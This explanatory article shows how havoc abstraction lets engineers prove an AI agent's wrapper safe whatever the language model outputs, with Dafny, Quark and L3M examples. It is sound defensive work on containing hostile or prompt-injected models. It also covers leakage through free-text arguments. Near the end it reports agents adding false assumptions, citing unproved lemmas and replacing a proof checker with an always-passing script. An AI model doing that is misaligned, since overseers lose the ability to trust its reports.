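# Havoc abstraction: proving a system safe when one component may output anything

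## What havoc means in program verification

Program verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property on every possible run. One of its basic statements, `havoc x`, gives the variable x an arbitrary value of its type, so any proof about the program must hold for every value x could receive. Verification engineers have used havoc for two decades to stand in for parts of a program whose behaviour they did not know or did not want to describe, and a call to a language model is one such part.

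For example, a small program might pay bills from an account with a spending limit of 100. On each round, it sends a language model the unpaid invoices and a record of the payments so far, and prompts it to choose the next payment. The model replies in text. Ordinary code, called the wrapper, receives the text, turns it into an amount, decides what to carry out, and makes the payment. The account's owner wants to know whether the program can ever spend more than 100.

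Running a language model many times and checking its answers can cover only a tiny fraction of its possible outputs. *BEAVER* (2025), a paper on verifying language model outputs, describes how a model builds its answer from tokens (words or pieces of words), taking each from a finite vocabulary until it emits an end marker. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible answers of exactly twenty tokens. Testing a billion answers a second for the age of the universe would cover fewer than 10^27 of them.

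Passing a test on one prompt does not show that the model will answer that same prompt the same way again. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025), Horace He sampled 1,000 answers to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" from the language model Qwen3-235B, at the setting that should always select the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 put Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The answers differed because the server's load affects how many requests it handles together, which changes the order in which it adds numbers and so changes the rounding. After He corrected this, all 1,000 answers matched. But the correction would not be enough for someone testing the bill payer, because the next invoice makes a new prompt, and whoever writes the invoice chooses the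 words in it.

### States, traces and invariants

A proof about every run needs a precise definition of a run. A state is an assignment of values to all the program's variables. The bill payer's state consists of the amount spent so far and the amount of the current payment. A step takes the program from one state to the next, and a trace is the sequence that records one whole run. In *Weakest-Precondition of Unstructured Programs*, Barnett and Leino use sequences of states that either go on forever or end in termination, error or infeasibility. A run ends in infeasibility when it contradicts an assumption. They define a program as correct if none of its traces ends in error.

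*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) deals with AI agents that act on the outside world, so it puts more into each entry of the trace: the state, the action that the language model returned, and the boundary event. A boundary event is an effect on the outside world, such as a payment, as represented in the formal model (the mathematical description of the system). For example, a trace of the bill payer could start with 0 spent, when the language model returns a payment of 60 and the money goes out. With 60 spent, it returns a payment of 50 and the wrapper refuses. With 60 still spent, it returns a payment of 40 and the money goes out, bringing the total to 100.

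A safety property is a claim that some bad thing never happens. If the claim is false, a finite piece of some trace is enough to show it, such as the payments up to the one that took the total to 130. "Every invoice eventually gets paid" is not a safety property, because no finite run can refute it (the payment might still come). A program can therefore be safe without doing its job. A wrapper that refuses every payment satisfies the spending limit, and Barnett and Leino's definition also counts a program that runs forever without error as correct.

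An invariant is a statement about the state that is true at every point of every trace. The account's owner wants "the amount spent is at most 100" to be an invariant.

### Havoc, assume and assert

Verifiers describe program behaviour with a few simple statements, three of which matter here. The first, `havoc x`, erases everything known about x and leaves every other variable unchanged. *Converting Imperative Programs to Formulas*, a university lecture by Kuncak, introduces it with the word's dictionary meaning, "wide and general destruction". The second, `assert P`, marks P as something to prove, and a trace that reaches it when P is false ends in error. The third, `assume P`, takes P for granted, so a trace that reaches it when P is false just stops, and nothing further needs to be proved about that trace.

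Havoc lets a variable take any value, and a following assume keeps only the traces that satisfy a condition. In Kuncak's example, a program sets y to 12, havocs x, and then assumes x + x = y, which leaves only the traces with x = 6. Ordinary assignment is a special case of this pattern, because setting x to an expression e has the same effect as havocking x and then assuming x = e, provided x does not occur in e. If x does occur in e, the equivalence can fail. For example, after `havoc x`, the statement `assume x = x + 1` leaves no traces, and any assertion placed after it holds only because no run reaches it.

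To turn a program into something provable, a verifier usually works backwards from the end. The weakest precondition of a statement S for a condition Q, written wp(S, Q), is the loosest condition on the state before S which guarantees that S does not go wrong and that Q holds if S finishes. For the three statements the rules are short, and the lecture slides *Hoare Logic* list them side by side:

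| Statement | Effect on a trace | Weakest precondition for Q |
|---|---|---|
| `havoc x` | x takes any value of its type | for all x, Q |
| `assume P` | the trace stops harmlessly if P is false | P implies Q |
| `assert P` | the trace ends in error if P is false | P and Q |

Under the havoc rule, Q must be true for every possible value of x after the statement, because nobody controls which value x takes. The precondition can therefore only concern the other variables. Course notes from the University of Iowa give two examples with an integer variable x that is declared without a value, which has the same effect as havoc. If the postcondition is 0 ≤ x, the precondition is "for all x, 0 ≤ x", which is false, so no starting state satisfies it. If the postcondition is 0 ≤ x·x, the precondition is true, so every starting state satisfies it.

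The last two rules cover assignment and sequencing. For an assignment `x := E`, the precondition is Q with E in place of x. For two statements in a row, the precondition of the second becomes the postcondition of the first.

### One payment, worked through

Here is one round of the bill payer. The variable `spent` holds the total so far, and `n` is the payment the language model returns, which can be any whole number from 0 up.

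```
havoc n
if spent + n ≤ 100 then
    spent := spent + n
assert spent ≤ 100
```

The first line replaces the language model. The `if` is the wrapper's check, and a rejected payment changes nothing. We want to know which states before the first line guarantee that the last line never fails.

Start at the bottom. Nothing comes after the assertion, so its precondition is just

spent ≤ 100.

Now the `if`, which has two branches. When the check passes, the assignment runs, and its rule puts spent + n in place of spent. The target on that branch becomes spent + n ≤ 100. When the check fails, nothing changes and the target stays spent ≤ 100. Each branch only has to deliver when the program actually takes it, so the precondition of the whole `if` is

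(spent + n ≤ 100 implies spent + n ≤ 100) and (spent + n > 100 implies spent ≤ 100).

The first half is true whatever the numbers are, since it has the same statement on both sides. That is the check doing its job: the condition the wrapper tested is exactly the condition the assertion needed. Only the second half remains, and the havoc at the top puts "for all n" in front of it:

for all n, (spent + n > 100 implies spent ≤ 100).

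If spent is at most 100 to begin with, the conclusion of that implication is true and n makes no difference. If spent is already above 100, take n = 0: the left side is true, the right side is false, and the formula fails. So the precondition holds exactly when

spent ≤ 100.

The condition no longer contains n. If the account was within its limit before the round, it is within its limit after the round, whether the language model returned 3, 31 or ten billion. Because the condition is the same before and after the round, the proof can continue from one payment to the next. Verifiers call such a condition an inductive invariant.

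Now delete the check, so that the program havocs n, adds it to `spent` and asserts the limit. The assignment rule gives spent + n ≤ 100 as before, and the havoc rule gives

for all n, spent + n ≤ 100.

This is false for every value of `spent`. Even an account with nothing spent fails at n = 101. No starting state is safe, so the only fix is to change the program. Barnett, Chang and colleagues, in *Boogie*, describe a verifier that encodes its formulas so that, when a proof fails, it can reconstruct the path through the program to the unproved assertion.

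Replacing the check with `assume spent + n ≤ 100` would let the proof go through with no condition on the starting state, but only by assuming that the language model never returns an excessive payment. Nobody knows whether that is true, and the `assume` statement would not reject such a payment if the model returned one.

### Why the proof carries over to the real system

A real language model will never return most of the amounts that havoc allows, but this doesn't weaken the proof. The proof shows that every trace in M, the set of traces the formal model allows, is safe. If M contains every trace in R, the set of traces the real system can produce, then every trace in R is also safe, whatever else M contains. M is then an over-approximation of R, meaning that it includes all the real behaviour and probably a lot of behaviour that never occurs.

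Havoc abstraction can produce false alarms, in which the proof fails even though the real system is safe. Suppose a particular language model only ever returns payments of 20 or less, and the wrapper has no check but stops after five payments. The total can't exceed 100, so no real run overspends. The havoc proof still fails, because n = 101 is among the modelled values. A failed proof therefore doesn't show that the real system is unsafe, only that any safety it has depends on something the formal model left out, in this case the size of the payments the language model returns. The same problem occurs when verifying ordinary programs. Barnett and colleagues havoc the program's entire memory of objects at the start of a loop that changes any of it, call the result "a sound but gross overapproximation", and then add facts back until the proof works.

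A claim about all traces in M also holds for all traces in R, but a claim that some trace exists in M need not hold in R. For example, the formal model may contain a run in which every invoice is paid on time, while the real system has no such run. The argument also assumes that R is contained in M, which the calculation above does not test. The calculation would be the same if the real wrapper had a second way of sending money that the formal model omitted.

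### Arbitrary does not mean random

In havoc, "an arbitrary value" means any possible value, with no probability attached. Suppose the payment were instead drawn uniformly at random from the whole numbers 0 to 999,999, with nothing spent yet and no check in place. The account would stay within its limit about 0.01% of the time. If a sensible language model chose the payment, the account might stay within its limit 99.99% of the time. The havoc calculation gives the same result for both. Without the check, the precondition is false, because a single bad value is enough to make it false, however rare that value is. With the check, the calculation shows that the account stays within its limit in both cases.

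Havoc allows the language model any response and does not predict which one it will give. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a paper on a small formal language for AI agents, represents the model in its proofs as an oracle, a function that supplies a response each time the program requests one. The theorems hold for every possible oracle, including the live language model. Probability enters only through a separate assumption that the responses follow a given distribution, and the proofs that cover all oracles do not need it.

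Moon and Varshney rank safety guarantees by the situations they cover. Testing gives empirical guarantees, which cover the inputs somebody tried. Distributional guarantees rank higher and cover inputs drawn from a stated distribution. Universal guarantees rank highest and cover every value of the action type, and Moon and Varshney place proofs by havoc in this group. This seems right as a ranking of coverage, but owners care about more than coverage. An owner may want to know how often the bill payer sends 40 to the wrong supplier, which can't be worked out from a proof of the spending limit. A well-founded probability would be a good answer to that question.

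### Where the statement comes from

Reasoning about programs that make arbitrary choices goes back to Dijkstra (1975), *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*. A guarded command is a list of statements that may run only when the condition in front of it is true. If several conditions are true, the program picks any one of them. Dijkstra's first example finds the larger of x and y. If x ≥ y, the answer is x, and if y ≥ x, the answer is y. When the two are equal, both conditions hold and either branch gives the right answer. The same paper introduced the weakest precondition. Its rule for such a choice has the same form as the havoc rule, because every branch that could run must lead to an acceptable result.

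Dijkstra admitted to "a considerable mental resistance" to nondeterministic programs. On the hardware of the time, a program that behaved differently on each run was usually a sign that the machine was broken.

The 1975 paper has no havoc statement, and its "Law of the Excluded Miracle" rules out `assume`. Under this law, no statement can guarantee a condition that is never true, but by the rule in the table, `assume false` guarantees every condition, since false implies everything. Later verification researchers allowed such statements because they were useful for writing proof problems as programs. Checkers for the programming languages Modula-3 and Java used guarded commands and weakest preconditions, and the Boogie verifier from Microsoft Research did the same in 2005. Its input language, BoogiePL, has havoc as a basic command, along with assert and assume. *This is Boogie 2*, Leino's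 2008 reference manual, renamed the language Boogie and presented it as a common middle layer for verifiers of many programming languages. Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, uses Boogie in this way, and Leino (2009), in *Specification and Verification of OO Software*, defines the meaning of Dafny programs by translating them into Boogie.

These tools mostly use havoc internally, to handle loops and procedure calls. A loop could run any number of times, so the verifier does not step through every iteration. Instead, as Leino (2008) explains in summer school lectures, it asserts the loop's invariant on entry, havocs every variable that the loop changes, and assumes the invariant again. Leino describes the havoc as a "fast forward" to an arbitrary iteration. The verifier then checks one pass through the loop body from there, assuming nothing about the changed variables except the invariant.

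The verifier treats procedure calls similarly, using the procedure's specification instead of its code. It asserts what the procedure requires before the call, havocs whatever the procedure may change, and assumes what the specification guarantees about the result. After a call to a sorting routine, for example, it can assume that the list is sorted. For a call to a language model, it can assume only the type of the returned value, so it must consider every value of that type.

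## Replacing the language model with an arbitrary choice of action

To apply havoc to a program that calls a language model, an engineer first finds the call, which in the bill payer is the line that sends the invoices to the model and waits for an answer. The engineer declares a type for the result, deletes the code behind the call, and runs the verifier on the rest. Because no code now defines the result, the wrapper passes only if it is safe for every value of the declared type.

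Here is the bill payer in Dafny, extended a little so that the language model can also ask the owner a question or stop.

```dafny
datatype Action =
    Pay(supplier: string, amount: nat)
  | Ask(question: string)
  | Stop

method {:extern} ChooseAction(prompt: string) returns (action: Action)

method Round(spent: nat, prompt: string) returns (total: nat)
  requires spent <= 100
  ensures total <= 100
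{
  total := spent;
  var action := ChooseAction(prompt);
  match action {
    case Pay(supplier, amount) =>
      if spent + amount <= 100 {
        total := spent + amount;   // the payment goes out here
      }
    case Ask(question) =>          // the owner sees the question
    case Stop =>
  }
}
```

The datatype at the top is the action space, the set of all values that the formal model allows the language model to return. `ChooseAction` stands in for the language model and has a return type but no body. The `requires` line gives the condition before a round, and the `ensures` line gives the condition after it. Dafny checks all three cases of `Action`. Only `Pay` can change the total, and the wrapper's test keeps the total within the limit, as in the earlier calculation.

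The `{:extern}` attribute marks code implemented outside Dafny, and according to the Dafny reference manual, it also determines whether a declaration can omit its body. Dafny has a havoc statement, written `action := *`. The external method has the same effect on the proof, and the engineer can still connect it to a real language model when the program runs.

Deleting the body doesn't affect the proof, because the verifier uses only a method's declaration when it checks the callers. In an example from the course notes *Software Specification*, the verifier can't prove in a caller that the absolute value `Abs(3)` is 3, because the declaration of `Abs` specifies only that the result is not negative.

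The declaration that Moon and Varshney use for real agent software is almost as bare as the one above. Their external method `GetActionFromLLM` receives the wrapper's constants and variables and returns an `Action`. Its one condition is that the wrapper's state is well formed before the call. It should have no `ensures` line, and it has none, because the verifier would accept that line without proof. An `ensures` line stating that payments never exceed 20 would have the same effect as the `assume` statement that allowed the unchecked bill payer to pass verification. Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, has a similar feature. Its guide page *Calling unverified code from verified code* describes an attribute that makes the tool accept a function's specification without processing its body, and notes that a wrong specification can subvert the guarantees.

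`ChooseAction` needs to be a method because the result of a Dafny function depends only on its inputs. Suppose the engineer declared `ChooseAction` as a function, and the wrapper called it once to check the amount and again to make the payment. The proof would succeed, because the same prompt would have to give the same amount both times. A real language model could return 40 on the first call and 4,000 on the second. With a method, each call is a separate havoc, so the proof fails, as it should.

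### What drops out of the formal model

After the replacement, the formal model contains no weights or training. The prompt is still an argument, but the result doesn't depend on it, so the same proof covers a careful prompt and one that an attacker wrote. Moon and Varshney exclude the AI model, the prompting, the training and the strategy for selecting actions from their trusted base, which is the list of unproved things that must be correct for the guarantee to hold.

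In *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, Metere (2026) makes the same choice for skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can load. Metere treats the language model as an adversary that may make any tool call the interface accepts, and does not model its internal state. Each call includes an operation, its arguments and the language model's reasoning. The check depends on the capability the call needs, such as network access, so persuasive reasoning does not affect it.

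The proof also requires no assumptions about the language model's memory or intent. A model might pay invoices correctly for 200 rounds and then try to empty the account. Moon and Varshney let the oracle's choice depend on the whole history so far, and the proof still covers this case because a havoc in each round allows every sequence of actions. For the same reason, the owner can switch to a newer model without redoing the proof, provided the new one connects to the wrapper in the same way.

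Replacing the language model with an arbitrary choice of action leaves the action type and how the wrapper handles each value of that type. Both are ordinary code, and most of the design effort goes into the type.

### Choosing the action type

Language models return text, so the most literal type for their output is `string`. With that type, the code that parses text into a payment is inside the verified wrapper, and the proof has to cover it for every possible text. Declaring `Action` instead leaves the parser outside the proof. Moon and Varshney declare `Action` and trust the parser to supply only values of that type, which raises the separate problem of text that doesn't parse into any action. Either way, the wrapper has a supplier and an amount to check.

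A third option is a general command. The type might have a single action, `Run(command: string)`, which the wrapper passes to a shell, the program that carries out typed commands on a computer. A theorem about every command covers more than a theorem about every payment, but it can establish less, because the wrapper receives only a string and not, as with `Pay`, an amount it can compare with the limit. The command `python pay.py` might send 5 or 5,000, depending on what the file contains, and proving which would require a formal model of the shell, the Python language, the file and the bank.

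We can still prove some things about `Run`, perhaps that the wrapper executes at most 50 commands a day or logs each one before executing it. Those theorems hold for every command, but they don't limit the spending. Moon and Varshney write that a generic shell "collapses the guarantee onto the primitive".

Filtering the commands doesn't make the general type workable. A list of forbidden commands has to be complete, because the verifier considers every string and a single harmful command missing from the list breaks the property. A list of permitted commands can work if somebody knows what each one does, but it replaces the general type with a short list of actions.

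*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a wrapper from Amazon that offers both kinds of tool. The paper assumes that an attacker controls some of the text the language model reads, and that the model does whatever that text tells it to. The file tools accept only paths of a type that cannot lead outside the agent's own directories, so the model cannot express a request to overwrite the user's login keys. The web tool needs a token that lists the hosts it may contact, and only one module of the program can create that token. The wrapper also has an unrestricted shell, which the agent gets only if a human grants the widest level of access. The paper places this shell "outside the confinement argument altogether". By default, the shell's commands are reviewed before they run, but the paper describes this review as a policy and not as a boundary.

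A narrow tool can often replace a shell command. In one example from Eisenach and colleagues, an agent asks to run a shell command that searches a source directory for the word TODO, and the reviewer points it to a file-search tool that does the same search and needs no review. However, they do not give a havoc proof for the whole L3M system. They prove theorems about individual checks and argue informally that the checks combine into a safe runtime.

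A short list also makes some proofs easier to compute. Metere sorts every tool call into one of the capabilities that a skill declares, or refuses it. With ten capabilities, each call has 11 possible outcomes, so a run of eight calls has 11^8 (about 214 million) possible traces at this level of detail, which is few enough for a program to check them all.

Metere uses the same count to calculate an upper limit of log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits, on the information a hostile language model could leak per call. This seems far too low for most real tools, because the formula counts only which capability a call uses. The call's arguments can also leak information, and a web address with 1,000 characters of free text can carry thousands of bits.

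The types of the arguments therefore matter as much as the number of actions. In the Dafny program above, `supplier` can be any string, so the proof allows the whole 100 to go to an attacker's account even though the spending limit holds. Moon and Varshney write that "an agent that cannot issue an action cannot succeed at it". If `supplier` were instead a choice among three approved companies, no action could name anyone else.

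This approach limits flexibility because each new supplier requires a change to the type, and each new kind of action adds a case to the proof. Moon and Varshney verified PocketFlow, a small agent framework with only four kinds of action, and they leave open whether the approach will scale to dozens.

### What the call may change

Besides returning a value, a call might change the program's data directly. A Dafny method can have a `modifies` clause that lists the objects it may change. `ChooseAction` has none, so the verifier assumes that the call leaves all existing objects unchanged.

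This is a reasonable assumption if the language model runs on another machine and only sends back text. It is false if, say, the library that makes the call also writes to the wrapper's payment log. The engineer then has to name the log in a `modifies` clause, and the verifier treats the log's contents as unknown after the call. If the wrapper computes `spent` from that log, the proof will correctly fail.

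Leaving out the `modifies` clause can make the verifier's assumptions contradictory, which is worse than hiding one change. *Modeling External State Correctly*, a page on the Dafny project's wiki, gives the example of a lookup table written in C#. The Dafny declaration of its `Put` method specified that the table would contain the new entry afterwards, but had no `modifies` clause. Dafny therefore assumed both that the table had changed and that it hadn't. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the verifier proved `assert false`.

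The wiki page recommends writing a dummy implementation in Dafny that satisfies the declaration. For `ChooseAction`, one line that always returns `Stop` is enough, because the declaration allows it to return any action. The dummy shows that the assumptions don't contradict each other, but they can still be wrong about the real component.

### Which other inputs to havoc

The language model is rarely the only part of an agent that an attacker can influence. *SafeHarness* (2026), a paper on a security architecture for agents, assumes an attacker who can write instructions into user input and tool outputs, change tool descriptions, and insert false entries into the conversation history, but cannot modify the weights or the wrapper's code. Eisenach and colleagues also distrust every tool result, plugin and file in a repository.

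Not all of these inputs need a havoc of their own. If the text of an invoice goes only into the prompt, the havoc on the language model already covers it, since the model's output is treated as arbitrary whatever the prompt contains. An input needs separate treatment when the wrapper uses it to decide something. For example, if the wrapper refuses any payment larger than the amount on the invoice, the engineer should havoc that amount, because whoever wrote the invoice chose it. The check then contributes nothing to the proof of the spending limit.

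The same test applies to files and conversation history. A wrapper might save `spent` to a file overnight and read it back in the morning. If the agent can write to that file, the value read back could be anything, including 0 after a day when 100 was spent. The engineer can havoc the value, which makes the proof fail, or prevent the agent from writing to the file and add the file's integrity to the trusted base. Eisenach and colleagues take the second approach with the ledger that records each agent's permissions, which only agents with the widest level of access can write to. The bill payer sends the language model a record of past payments, but the wrapper should compute the total from its own variable and never from that conversation.

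Human decisions can be havocked too. If the owner may approve payments above the limit, the owner's decision becomes an arbitrary yes or no. "The amount spent is at most 100" is then no longer an invariant, but "the amount spent never exceeds 100 without an approval" can be one.

Other agents cause a different problem when they act on the same resource. If two bill payers share an account and each keeps its own total, each can stay within its limit of 100 while together they spend 200. The formal model then needs either a shared total that may change between one agent's steps or a separate allowance for each agent. L3M uses allowances for its budget of language model calls. A parent agent lends part of its budget to its children, and a theorem shows that all the agents together cannot make more calls than the top-level agent's budget allows. So far the theorem covers only a single batch of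 loans.

Each extra havoc makes the theorem cover more situations but also makes a false alarm more likely. The proof depends on an assumption about any input that is not havocked, so that assumption belongs on the list of things the owner has to trust.

### The pattern before language models

Engineers were proving systems safe around arbitrary components long before language models existed. In hardware verification, a cut point disconnects a signal from the circuitry that drives it and leaves it as a free input, which can take any value at each clock cycle. A proof that an operating system isolates programs from one another must also hold for an arbitrary user process. Moon and Varshney compare their method to hardware memory protection, which isolates processes regardless of what the running process attempts.

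The closest precedent is Quark, a web browser that Jang, Tatlock and Lerner presented in 2012 in *Establishing Browser Security Guarantees through Formal Shim Verification*. Quark runs WebKit, a large and error-prone page-rendering engine, behind a small verified kernel. Each tab runs WebKit in its own sandbox and must request network connections, cookies and screen space from the kernel. Jang and colleagues assume that an attacker can take over any component that handles internet content except the kernel.

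The kernel is a loop much like the bill payer's. On each pass it picks a channel with something to read, takes one message, and responds. Each message is one of a short list of actions, with arguments. For example, `GetSoc(host, port)` is a request for an open connection to a server. Each tab has a domain, such as google.com, which the user enters when opening it. If the requested host belongs to that domain, the kernel opens the connection and hands it to the tab. Otherwise it returns an error.

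Jang and colleagues wrote the kernel and its proofs in Coq, a proof assistant. They never use the word havoc, but their axiom for reading n bytes from a channel has the same effect, because it specifies nothing about the bytes except that there are n of them. The proofs therefore apply equally to healthy and hijacked tabs.

They specified which sequences of system calls the kernel may make, proved that the kernel makes no others, and derived the security properties from that specification:

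- The kernel's response to a request depends only on the request and on certain control keys that the user has pressed.
- One tab cannot affect how the kernel responds to another.
- No tab receives a connection to a server outside its domain, except for a few extra hosts that Jang and colleagues listed by hand for popular sites.
- Tabs can read and set cookies only for their own domain.
- The address bar always shows the domain of the current tab.

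The proofs took about five lines for each line of kernel code, and the kernel is roughly a thousandth the size of WebKit:

| Part of Quark | Lines of code | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | 859 | proved |
| Statements of the security properties | 142 | trusted |
| Kernel proofs | 4,383 | checked by Coq |
| Basic operations in OCaml and C | 538 | trusted |
| WebKit | 969,109 | untrusted |

The whole Quark browser took about six person-months, while Jang and colleagues put the verification of the operating system kernel seL4 at more than 13 person-years. Quark loaded the ten most popular websites 24% more slowly on average than an ordinary WebKit browser.

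The trusted base also includes Coq's proof checker, the OCaml compiler and runtime, the operating system and the sandbox. The sandbox matters most for the comparison with AI agents. If a hijacked tab could open a network connection by itself, the theorems about `GetSoc` would still be true, but they wouldn't protect anyone. Moon and Varshney use the term "effect exclusivity" for the corresponding assumption about agents, that every real effect of the agent passes through the verified wrapper and appears in the formal model as a boundary event.

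Some properties could not be proved because they concern what happens inside the arbitrary component. For example, browsers normally let a page display an image from another site but don't let the page's scripts freely read that site's data. Quark's kernel can control whether a tab receives a file, but WebKit determines what the tab does with it, so Jang and colleagues left enforcement of this rule to WebKit's unverified code.

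Free-text arguments were also a problem in Quark. A tab can fetch public pages from other domains with a message called `GetURL`, so a hijacked tab could leak its own domain's cookies by writing them into the address it requests. An even narrower interface would have reduced compatibility further, and Quark already didn't support third-party cookies or pages that combine logged-in content from several sites.

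## Proving that an invariant holds on every possible trace

The havoc calculation for the bill payer covered a single round, but an agent may run for thousands of rounds, and nobody knows in advance how many. Engineers get from one round to all of them by induction. They choose a statement about the state, call it Inv, and prove two things:

- Inv holds in the initial state.
- Whenever Inv holds in a state, it also holds in the next state, whichever action the language model returns.

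If s –a→ s′ means that action a can take the program from state s to state s′, the second condition is

for all s, a and s′: if Inv(s) and s –a→ s′, then Inv(s′).

These two conditions are enough to prove that Inv holds on traces of any length. If Inv were false somewhere on a trace, there would be a first state where it was false. That state can't be the initial state, by the first condition. So Inv would be true in the state just before it, and a single step would lead from there to a state where Inv is false, which the second condition rules out.

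The "for all a" expresses the havoc. The "for all s" covers every state that satisfies Inv, including states the program can never reach, and this causes most of the practical difficulty. An invariant that meets both conditions is called inductive. *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adds a third condition, that Inv must imply the safety property the engineer wants.

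Proofs about real agent software have the same structure. The Dafny proof by Moon and Varshney has one lemma for the initial state and one for the step. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system for agents in which a value can reach a sensitive tool only if the user typed it or approved that exact value for that tool. The paper derives this rule from an invariant that holds initially and that every operation preserves.

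### Why a clever strategy gains nothing

The step condition applies to one action at a time, but a capable language model can plan ahead. It might study the wrapper's source code, test which payments get refused, and wait to make its real attempt until the owner is away. It isn't obvious that a proof about single steps covers such a plan.

Moon and Varshney treat a strategy as a function from the history so far to an action. The function can be arbitrarily complex, with plans, memory and a copy of the safety proof. But it returns one action per round, so each run contains just one sequence of actions. The induction already covers every sequence, so any sequence a strategy could produce is safe.

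This is still true when a language model samples its words at random, because fixing the random numbers makes it return one definite sequence, like any other strategy. The invariant holds for every outcome of the random numbers, so it holds with certainty, not just with high probability. The wrapper may also make choices, such as which of two waiting invoices to process first. One strategy can then lead to several traces, but each trace still contains a single sequence of actions.

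Jiang and colleagues use this argument to simplify their formal model. Their attacker's outputs depend only on the position in the run (first event, second event and so on), not on what has happened so far. The proof still covers attackers who react to events, because for any run with a reactive attacker, some non-reactive attacker produces the same outputs in the same order, and the proof covers every non-reactive attacker.

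The argument works for properties of a single trace, such as a spending limit, but some properties compare two traces. For example, Jiang and colleagues also prove that untrusted memory influences the agent only through what the system displays for approval. In other words, two runs with different hidden memory but the same displays and decisions must behave the same way. A person who reacts to events might decide differently in the two runs, so replacing that person with one fixed sequence of decisions needs further justification. Jiang and colleagues justify it in a written argument outside the computer-checked proof.

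### An account with two steps

Suppose the owner of the bill payer wants each payment to take two steps, a proposal and a confirmation. The wrapper stores three whole numbers, all starting at 0. `spent` is its own running total, `pending` is the payment waiting for confirmation, and `paid` is the money actually sent. The language model can return two actions:

```
Propose(n):
    if spent + n ≤ 100 then
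        pending := n

Confirm:
    spent := spent + pending
    paid := paid + pending       // the money goes out here
    pending := 0
```

Here n can be any natural number, and the two actions can come in any order. A language model that keeps pushing at the limit might produce this trace:

| Action | spent | pending | paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose(60) | 0 | 60 | 0 |
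| Confirm | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Propose(50) | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Propose(40) | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Confirm | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Confirm | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The wrapper refuses the proposal of 50, and the last Confirm sends nothing because nothing is pending.

The candidate invariant "spent is at most 100" is true at every point of every trace, but it is not inductive. It holds in a state with 80 spent and 50 pending, but Confirm then raises `spent` to 130.

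The program can never reach that state. The wrapper accepts a proposal of 50 only when `spent` is at most 50, and `spent` can't change after that until a Confirm, which also clears `pending`. But the step condition covers every state in which `spent` is at most 100, including this one. The candidate invariant leaves out the fact that makes the state impossible, so the proof can't use that fact.

The remedy is to put the missing fact into the invariant. Engineers call this strengthening, because the new statement is true of fewer states. The strengthened invariant is

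spent + pending ≤ 100 and paid = spent.

There are four cases to check, with a prime marking the values after the step.

**Initial state.** All three numbers are 0, so the sum is 0 and `paid` equals `spent`.

When the wrapper accepts **Propose(n)**, it sets `pending` to n and changes nothing else. The new sum is `spent` + n, which the wrapper has just checked is at most 100. `paid` and `spent` don't change, so they are still equal.

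**Propose(n), refused.** Nothing changes, so the invariant still holds.

**Confirm.** The new values are spent′ = spent + pending, paid′ = paid + pending and pending′ = 0. For the first half of the invariant,

spent′ + pending′ = (spent + pending) + 0 ≤ 100,

because the sum was at most 100 before the step. For the second half,

paid′ = paid + pending = spent + pending = spent′,

because `paid` equalled `spent` before the step.

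The invariant therefore holds on every trace. It also gives the owner the limit on real money. `pending` is never below 0, so `spent` is at most spent + pending, which is at most 100, and `paid` equals `spent`. (With negative payments this last step would fail.)

The proof step for accepting a proposal relies on the wrapper's check and doesn't use the old sum. Confirm has no check, so its proof step relies entirely on the invariant, which guarantees that what the wrapper checked at the proposal still holds when the money goes out.

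Both halves of the invariant are necessary. Suppose we replaced "paid equals spent" with the weaker "paid is at most 100", which is all the owner asked for. A state with 0 spent, 50 pending and 90 paid would satisfy the weaker invariant, but Confirm would then raise paid to 140.

Some verifiers use k-induction, which assumes that the property held in the last k states instead of only the last one. This often helps, but it doesn't here. From a state with 80 spent and 50 pending, the language model can make k − 1 proposals that the wrapper refuses, and then confirm the pending 50. `spent` is then at most 100 for k states in a row and 130 in the next, however large k is. *Combining k-Induction with Continuously-Refined Invariants* (2015) describes the general problem, which is that k-induction alone doesn't distinguish reachable states from unreachable ones. It solves this by adding separately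 proved invariants, which amounts to strengthening again.

### Finding a strong enough invariant

For the two-step account, we can guess the missing fact from the bad state. Real systems usually need several such facts. The PocketFlow proof by Moon and Varshney aims to show that the agent reads files only inside its workspace, calls only approved tools, and stays within a maximum number of steps. Their inductive invariant also has to include bookkeeping conditions that no owner would ask for, such as the recorded history having the right length for the step count.

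Sometimes the missing facts concern a different part of the state. Raft is a protocol in which a group of servers elects leaders for numbered terms, and one of its safety properties is that no term has two leaders. A proof in *TLAPS-Bench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adds the facts that every leader has votes from a majority and that each server votes for at most one candidate per term. Any two majorities share a voter, so a term can't have two leaders.

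The IC3 algorithm automates the search. It looks for a state that satisfies the current candidate invariant but can break the safety property in one step, then works backwards through the states that could lead there. If it reaches an initial state, the system has a real bug. If it runs out of earlier states first, it adds a clause that excludes the state where it stopped, and repeats until no bad states remain and the clauses are inductive. For the two-step account, it might find the state with 80 spent and 50 pending, and "spent + pending ≤ 100" would be a suitable clause.

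Cao and colleagues had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, propose the clauses, while conventional tools found the bad states and tested each proposal. One of their 29 test protocols was two-phase commit, in which several machines agree to carry out or abandon a transaction. The language model ran out of time after 44 attempts when it was prompted for a complete invariant. With IC3 guiding it, the protocol was solved in 171 seconds with two calls to the language model. Across all 29 protocols, the language model solved 23 on its own and all 29 with IC3.

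Larger systems are still difficult. In November 2026, Cheng and colleagues gave AI agents 70 properties of real systems to prove, without hints about the invariants. The best agent, using GPT-6.1 Sol, proved 31. Most failed attempts were incomplete proofs, in which the agent either didn't find a strong enough invariant or didn't connect its lemmas to the target. The benchmark drops tasks once they become easy, so 31 out of 70 probably understates how well agents would do on a system as small as PocketFlow.

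Nobody has to trust the language model that suggests an invariant, because the verifier rejects any invariant that fails. This is true only if the model can't change the problem it was given or the verifier. Cheng and colleagues caught agents adding a false assumption, citing a lemma they had never proved, and replacing the proof checker with a script that always reported success. They now keep the system description read-only and recheck each proof in a fresh environment.

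### Reading a failed proof

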